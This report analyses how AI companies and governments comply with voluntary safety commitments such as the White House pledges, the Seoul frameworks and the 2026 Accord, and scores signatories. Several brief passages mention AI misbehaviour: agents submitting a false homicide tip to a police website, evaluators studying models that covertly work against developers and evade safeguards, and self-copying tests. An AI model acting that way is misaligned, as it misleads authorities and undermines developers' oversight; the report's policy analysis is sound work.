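# Why AI developers and governments fail to carry out the safety commitments they sign

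## What has been signed, and what counts as failing to carry it out

AI safety commitments are promises by AI developers and governments to limit the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Since 2023, companies and governments have signed declarations at international summits, pledges at the White House, and codes of conduct from the G7 and the European Union. Most concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Drafters were mainly concerned about help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. Almost all of the commitments are voluntary. Signatories have carried out some on time and others late, in part, or not at all.

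In this report, a signed commitment is a promise about AI safety that several companies or governments endorse in a shared text, whether or not it is legally binding. Policies that a company writes alone do not count, though one of the agreements relies mostly on them.

### The agreements

Companies signed first, in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised, among other things, to red-team new models (have people attack them to find weaknesses), to guard unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy), and to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional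 Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's successor revoked his executive order on AI on taking office, but nobody revoked the voluntary commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*.

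The G7 governments wrote their own code the same autumn, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance". Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report their progress to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They submitted 25 reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had pledged to use a revised form when the OECD (2026) launched it in May. OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that the links open, but they do not verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

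Two days after the G7 code appeared, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. In the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to identify shared risks, build "respective risk-based policies" and support an international research network. They encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities but placed no obligations on them. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for companies and a promise by ministers to work on shared risk thresholds.

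After Seoul the summits moved away from severe risk. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes the shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to "real-world impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI. In New Delhi 89 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration with seven pillars, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Companies separately signed two voluntary commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls safety commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes them as covering how to measure AI's economic use and how to test systems across languages and cultures, so they have little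 bearing on weapons or loss of control.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs from the rest because it is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the Act's duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, bind them anyway, and the code is a way to show that they meet those duties. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, while Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation. According to the European Commission, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

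The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page agreement between President Trump and six companies. It has no legal force and provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

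| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Main promises | Deadline | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies; 8 more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Red-team models, protect weights, share information on risks, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports | None | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Open to any organisation | 11 actions, including risk testing, incident reporting and security controls | None; yearly reports for those that take part | OECD collects reports without verifying their substance |
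| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand in October 2024 | Identify shared risks, build national policies, support research | None, beyond a further meeting in 2024 | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies; 4 more in February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; hold back models whose risks stay above them | The AI summit in France, February 2025 | No official body; the non-profit METR keeps a list |
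| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | Some 60 countries, without the US and the UK | Make AI accessible, trustworthy and sustainable | None | Nobody |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | About 26 companies at launch; xAI for one chapter | Transparency, respect for copyright, and management of severe risks from the most advanced models | AI Act duties apply from 2 August 2025 | European Commission, under the AI Act |
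| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | Seven pillars, from skills and access to trustworthy AI | None reported | None reported |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, including Indian firms | Measure AI's economic use; test systems across languages and cultures | None reported | None reported |
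| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | None reported | Each company's own auditor and board committee |

### How the Seoul commitments work

The Seoul text comes closest of the voluntary texts to a testable promise, because it specifies a document to publish and a deadline. The sixteen original signatories committed to publishing a safety framework before the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which risks it tests for, which results require action, and what that action is. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, days before the summit.

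The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the document archive AGORA, commit each company to assessing a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and checks how close each model has come to them. It explains in advance which safeguards it will apply and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model. It also assigns staff and resources to this work and reports publicly on its progress, but may withhold details that would increase risk or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

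The shared text contains no thresholds. Each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined, the company should explain how it chose them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The signatories therefore share an outline, while each company's specific commitments are in a document that it wrote and can revise. Under the Seoul text, a company's approach "may evolve", provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons.

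Companies fill in the outline quite differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". Microsoft sorts models into four levels by qualitative judgement. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and much less on catastrophic risks. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for updating the policy.

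One reason to build an agreement this way is that in 2024 nobody had a settled method for measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a fixed number in the shared text might have been wrong within months. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. The drawback is that each company writes the rule that binds it. Later texts narrow this freedom somewhat. The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

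### Five ways of falling short

Non-compliance covers more than open refusal. Five kinds recur:

- Ignoring: six Seoul signatories (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list.
- Delay: xAI, an original signatory, still had only a draft when METR drew up an earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* after the deadline, and finished its framework later.
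- Partial performance: IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks.
- Narrow reading: the White House commitments on particular models covered, in July 2023, only models more powerful than any then released, so a signatory could skip red-teaming for one slightly weaker than GPT-4 and stay within the letter.
- Rewriting: a company whose framework requires a halt at a certain test result could raise that threshold when a model came near it.

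The examples for narrow reading and rewriting are illustrations of what the texts permit, with no particular company in view.

In practice, these kinds of failure overlap. Outsiders often can't tell whether a signatory is ignoring a commitment or is late in meeting it until it delivers what it promised. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release had still not done so in April 2024. At that date, an observer could have classed this as either ignoring or delay. A signatory that appears to ignore a commitment may also be reading it narrowly. The Seoul commitments concern only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that builds no such models might argue that it doesn't need a framework, although the text requires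 one from every signatory.

Partial performance also takes some care to establish. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, which signatories may define by estimates of risk or by the context of use rather than by capability. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but their absence from those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia does not by itself prove a breach.

It is hardest to judge non-compliance when a company rewrites its policy, because a conscientious company would also do this as testing improves. OpenAI replaced a "beta" framework with a second version between the two editions of METR's list, but that alone doesn't show non-compliance. A revision counts as non-compliance when the new policy no longer does what the Seoul text requires, or when the company gives no reasons. A revision that weakens a safeguard may still satisfy the text completely if the company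 publishes an explanation, which is a fair criticism of the text.

### Compliance and effect

A signatory can comply without changing anything. METR dates the first safety framework to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and a developer that already had one could meet the main Seoul requirement with little further work. The White House list has entries of the same sort. Companies promised to develop frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, which is close to a description of their business. They also promised to protect unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and a company with a valuable model has every commercial reason to do that unprompted. (Even so, Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that most signatories had done it.)

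Conversely, a company could break its commitment by publishing a thin framework nine months late, yet signing would still have had an effect if the company would otherwise have written nothing. Measuring that effect requires knowing what the company would have done had it never signed, which nobody observes. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing that lists the steps they took on each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether anyone changed course. Their scores measure publicly documented compliance, so they cannot show whether signing had an effect, and they may miss work that a company did but did not publish.

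Compliance rates can therefore be misleading. Signatories may have a high rate only because they promised what they were already doing, or a low one only because they promised something difficult.

### A condition for compliance

Standard reasoning about deterrence, which owes much to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, offers a simple way to organise several of the proposed causes. Suppose that a signatory weighs only costs. Keeping the commitment costs it C: staff time, a later release, customers who go to a faster rival. If it breaks the commitment, someone detects the breach with probability p, and it then pays a penalty F. It also gives up R, the value it places on keeping its word, whether or not anyone notices. The average cost of a breach is p × F + R, so the signatory complies when

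C ≤ p × F + R

A company might commit to tests that would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. If the chance of detection is one in five and the penalty is $100 million, the expected penalty for skipping the tests is $20 million, so the company runs them only if keeping its word is worth at least $30 million to it. Doubling the chance of detection lowers that figure to $10 million. If there is no penalty, the figure is $50 million whatever the chance of detection.

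Besides fines, F includes lost customers, resignations and harsher treatment by regulators, since each of these depends on somebody finding out. The voluntary texts carry no formal penalties, so for them F consists entirely of such reactions, and where these are weak the condition reduces to C ≤ R. One would then expect companies to keep only the promises that are easy to carry out. Publishing a framework takes some months of staff work, while a company that holds back a finished model may lose its lead. A company can sincerely value its word and still publish the framework without holding back the model.

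In the condition, competition affects C, weak verification affects p, and missing penalties affect F. A company that signs for its reputation may have a low R because it gets most of the benefit when it signs.

Several other causes do not fit the formula. If a text is so unclear that people cannot agree on what would breach it, p has no definite meaning. If each company would willingly comply as long as the others did, the obstacle is mistrust, and a larger penalty for one company does little to reassure it about the rest. The formula also assumes a single decision-maker, but in a large company the policy staff who sign and the product staff who set release dates may answer to different managers, and a government may inherit a commitment signed by predecessors it campaigned against. Finally, a leader who would accept a loss to see a rival lose more is not minimising his own losses, so his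 behaviour, if it occurs, needs an explanation from the psychology of groups and rivals.

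## How far companies have done what they signed

Compliance varies by agreement. By the end of 2024, the average signatory of the White House commitments had publicly documented about half of what it promised. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. Compliance also varies widely between companies, and companies have kept some promises far more often than others.

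### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on evidence available by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the text describes. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

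For example, the commitment to protect unreleased model weights was scored on three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%. It earned the first point by describing its security practices, such as controls that need two people to act together, and the second because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the framework discusses access-management tools without specifically stating that they restrict access to weights.

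Amazon scored 33% on the same commitment. It had described how it secures model weights on its cloud service, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme specific to Nova, its flagship model, though it may have one.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators on which it earned a point. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points, or 13%. The average was 53% in the preprint, while Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version. The preprint breaks the scores down by commitment:

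| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
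| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The two sets of figures for protecting model weights differ because of Palantir. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% and count Palantir among eleven companies with no points. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Protection of weights has the lowest score with either figure.

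The 92% at the top of the table overstates how well companies did, because half of the signatories made no models that produce audio or images. The commitment did not apply to them, and the researchers gave each one the full four points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment. All sixteen signatories also received a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Apple scored four points in total, while a company that made only text models, joined the consortium and did nothing else would have scored five.

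The researchers were also generous in crediting any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were less willing to accept a company's own account of its compliance. Salesforce received no point for citing a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

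The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had already used a different method. A year after the seven original signatories signed, she asked them how they had met each commitment, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found evidence of work on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and on rewards for outsiders, and they say their own findings largely agree with hers. This agreement is some reassurance, although both methods relied on what companies chose to disclose.

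### The Seoul frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to count. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline for publishing them as 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that its Seoul Commitment Tracker had found most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least one component of the promise. This is a demanding standard, since a company could publish a framework and still miss a component. METR, which checks only whether a framework exists, listed Meta among the companies that had published one.

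METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December, so nearly all the companies that published one that year did so within weeks of the deadline. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung, according to METR, had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honour the commitment. METR's count gives the same total if IBM and Samsung are treated as failures.

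In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered seven of the twenty signatories. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none sixteen months after the deadline.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a comparable text at home, promising to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between commitment and practice, citing a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. But in the passages they quote, the companies promise to test their models and don't mention publishing the results, so a developer that published nothing may still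 have complied.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, organised under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance then graded each company from A to F, against fixed standards, in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score, where A is 4.0 and F is zero.

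| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Signed; framework published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Signed; framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Signed; framework published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Signed; framework published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Signed; no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Not signed |
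| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Signed; framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Signed; no framework |

(OpenAI has a C in the institute's table of grades and a C+ in the accompanying text.)

These grades mostly measure safety practice in general. Only a few of the indicators concern a signed commitment, such as the one on the Seoul commitments, which is one of ten in the information-sharing domain. Others cover safety benchmark results, whistleblower protection, and military use. A company could therefore keep every promise it had signed and still get a C.

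The Seoul indicator goes further than METR's count by recording whether a company has put its framework into practice. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress. "Substantially implemented" means that most of a framework's policies and safeguards are fully in operation. Anthropic's rating, at least, is based on the company's own answer to the survey.

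Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four received lower grades in the later edition, one received a higher grade and three kept the same grade. The comparison is imperfect, because the institute added two indicators between editions, on serious safety incidents and military use.

The institute also campaigns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can reject that position without breaking any commitment it has signed. The outside reviewers did the grading, which limits the institute's influence on the results, but the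 institute chose the indicators and the reviewers.

### Limits of the scores

Outsiders find it hard to tell a company that acts in private from one that does nothing. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that the only evidence the signatories of the White House commitments promised to publish was the public reports on their models.

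Lack of disclosure is the greatest problem for security, where a company has good reason to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute concluded that it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues recorded zeros when companies disclosed nothing. This is reasonable, because at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping a thief. Still, their 17% figure is not an estimate of how many safeguards companies have in place.

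Errors can also flatter the companies. The institute cannot independently check what they report and has to assume that it is true.

The results also depend on how the raters weight different promises. Wang and colleagues count every indicator equally, so public reporting is worth seven points and rewards for outsiders only two. Counting each commitment equally instead lowers the average from 53% to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google, but OpenAI stays first and Apple last. This is a fairly mild change in the weights, and someone mainly worried about biological weapons, who would give far more weight to red-teaming than to publishing a list of appropriate uses, might rank the companies differently. In the institute's index, each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results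 with other weights.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores in the index differ by 0.01, and both received a D- for their safety frameworks, which neither has published. The institute attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. One pair of companies is too few to settle whether signing changes what companies do, but any effect on Z.ai is not visible in these scores.

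### Who complies, and with what

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, do much better than other signatories at carrying out their commitments. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. By December 2025, all six had also published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories.

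The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. This largely repeats the finding about forum members, because the first seven were the forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, and has published no Seoul framework either. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early does little in itself.

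Part of the forum members' lead comes from the scoring method. Members earned up to two of the 30 points largely because belonging to the forum counted as sharing information, which accounts for at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups. The forum also publishes technical guidance, partly to help companies comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices were already closer to the commitments. They also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights fits them poorly. Low scores may therefore reflect poorly targeted commitments as well as companies' reluctance to carry them out.

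Companies also publish information about their models more readily than they secure them. All sixteen described what their models can do, and fifteen listed unsuitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the text, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Some of this gap comes from the method, since researchers can see a published report but usually can't see a security measure. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are a useful check on this, because they only work if companies advertise them. Eight of the sixteen companies still scored zero on that commitment.

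The reporting commitment allows a stronger check, because every promise in it was a promise to publish. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, although the text lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards companies for describing what their models can do. Companies have less to gain from describing how those models failed tests. The difference in compliance is therefore partly between publishing and securing, and partly between disclosures that help sell a product and those that may not. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that burden them least.

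Companies that have safety frameworks keep revising them. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards, and Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026. Frameworks became fuller as deadlines under US and EU rules approached, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the promises to stop became weaker over the same period.

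In METR's December 2025 comparison, only six of the twenty signatories had written conditions for halting both development and deployment, as the Seoul promise required: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June 2026, the institute's reviewers had concluded that four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pledge and that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause in February 2026.

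A weakened policy can still include conditions for halting. METR found them in OpenAI's current framework, the April 2025 version that the reviewer criticised. The institute did not assess G42 or Microsoft, so their policies may or may not have weakened too.

The four companies that loosened their promises to stop also received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks. General neglect of safety commitments would not produce this pattern. Any explanation of their non-compliance has to account for why they put so much work into the documents and then weakened the part that would require the biggest sacrifice.

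## Commitments worded so that a breach is hard to establish

People who draft a joint commitment want as many signatures as possible, and the easiest way to get them is to choose words that each party can interpret in its own way. Suppose a summit host wants developers to test every model before release, and three companies would tolerate delays of up to 30, 14 and 2 days. If the host requires 14 days of testing, only two companies sign. If the host requires 2 days, all three sign, but the two more willing companies commit to much less than they would have accepted. If the host instead requires "adequate testing", all three sign, and each can later claim that whatever it did was adequate. The companies still disagree about how much testing is needed, but this may go unnoticed until one of them releases a model.

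In the condition for compliance, C ≤ p × F + R, loose wording lowers p even when everyone can see what the company did. It helps to split p into two parts. Someone has to learn what the company did, with probability d, and the people whose reaction matters have to agree that it was a breach, with probability q:

p = d × q

If a release is fully public, the chance of discovery, d, is 1. With a one-in-five chance that customers, regulators and journalists agree that the release broke the commitment as written, and a penalty of $100 million, the company's expected cost is $20 million. A company that hid an obvious breach and had a one-in-five chance of discovery would face the same expected cost. More disclosure would raise that cost for the company that hid its breach, but only clearer wording or an accepted judge would raise it for the company that acted in public.

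Companies and governments negotiated these texts in private, so the evidence that drafters loosened the wording to win signatures is mostly indirect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came close to describing the process when he called the 2026 White House Accord "an accord that the whole industry could come to". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), which reported the remark, also said that the signatories differed over how serious the risks were. But Zuckerberg didn't mention any stronger draft, and Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign even this text.

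The Seoul text shows signs of the same process. In AGORA's copy, the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. It qualifies, for instance, the commitments to assess risks during training and to consult home governments about thresholds. The drafters did not specify who decides what is appropriate.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) gives political scientists and lawyers a standard way to compare agreements. It rates rules from low to high on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorised third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently, so a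 voluntary guideline can be much more precise than a binding treaty.

The table applies these dimensions to one promise from Seoul and one from the White House Accord as the companies signed it in September 2026. The scores are rough judgements.

| Dimension | Seoul: hold back a model if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold | Accord: have an outsider assess the company's controls |
|---|---|---|
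| Obligation | Low. Companies "commit" to it, but the commitments are voluntary and their approaches "may evolve" | Low. The signatories "believe" that companies "should" do it, though they add that their own companies "are committed" |
| Precision | Low to moderate. The required act is clear, but each company sets the threshold and judges its own safeguards | Low. There is no date, test method or duty to publish |
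| Delegation | Low. Nobody outside the company has to confirm its judgement | Low to moderate. An outsider checks the controls, but the company chooses the outsider, who has no authority over disputes about the Accord |

Critics tend to consider the Accord weaker than the Seoul commitments, and it is less precise. But it goes slightly further on delegation to outsiders, since the Seoul commitments only require companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks.

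### The text of the White House Accord

The Accord is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. That is less than half the length of the Seoul text. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contains most of the wording. The signatories first state their belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They then list four layers of controls and audits that each company should have, from internal controls up to an independent committee of the board.

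Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the pact's wording with what is required of companies' agreements with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former committee official writes in the article that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because they are unfalsifiable. A company that believed it should hire an auditor but never hired one would not have contradicted a sentence worded that way. According to the official, the pact uses "will" only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

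This reading is a little too harsh. Near the end, the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. Most people would call that a promise. It strengthens the obligation without making it more precise, because it sets no date, and a company that has done nothing can reply that it still intends to act.

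Vague wording also makes a breach hard to establish. Controls have to be "robust", cover "areas like" cybersecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. One could argue that the agents used a technical system in an unintended way, so the developer's controls failed. One could just as well argue that the clause is about break-ins and that any visitor can send a tip through a website, and no one is responsible for deciding which reading applies.

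In response to the disclosure, the White House told the Associated Press that notification and remediation were "not optional". The Accord includes remediation, but none of the four layers includes notifying the government, so officials and signatories could already disagree about what the companies are obliged to do.

The Accord's signatories named no auditor and attached no penalty. They suggested that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the voluntary commitments of 2023 had.

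### What the signatories did by December 2026

When the Associated Press asked the six companies about the Accord in October, they mostly described work already under way. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing collaborations with industry groups. Meta cited updated standards for its most capable models and changes to its board's governance. Google referred to a post by its chief executive about appropriate testing. Nvidia and xAI did not respond. The White House did not directly say how it would monitor any of this.

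The government's own work began on 15 October, when its AI task force adopted a charter with a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

OpenAI has taken the most visible step. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's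 own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as involving six people for four months with "scoped rules of access". Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI wrote that these efforts "also support our commitments" under the Accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger promise on 12 September, 17 days before the signing, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme plausibly meets the Accord and does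 not meet Altman's pledge.

This is about as close as the subject comes to a controlled comparison of wording, because both judgements concern the same programme and the same facts. Critics can measure "employee-level access" against the access that employees are known to have. Almost any arrangement with a competent outsider counts as working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

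On 3 December the task force and the six companies added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the main ones from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

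The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

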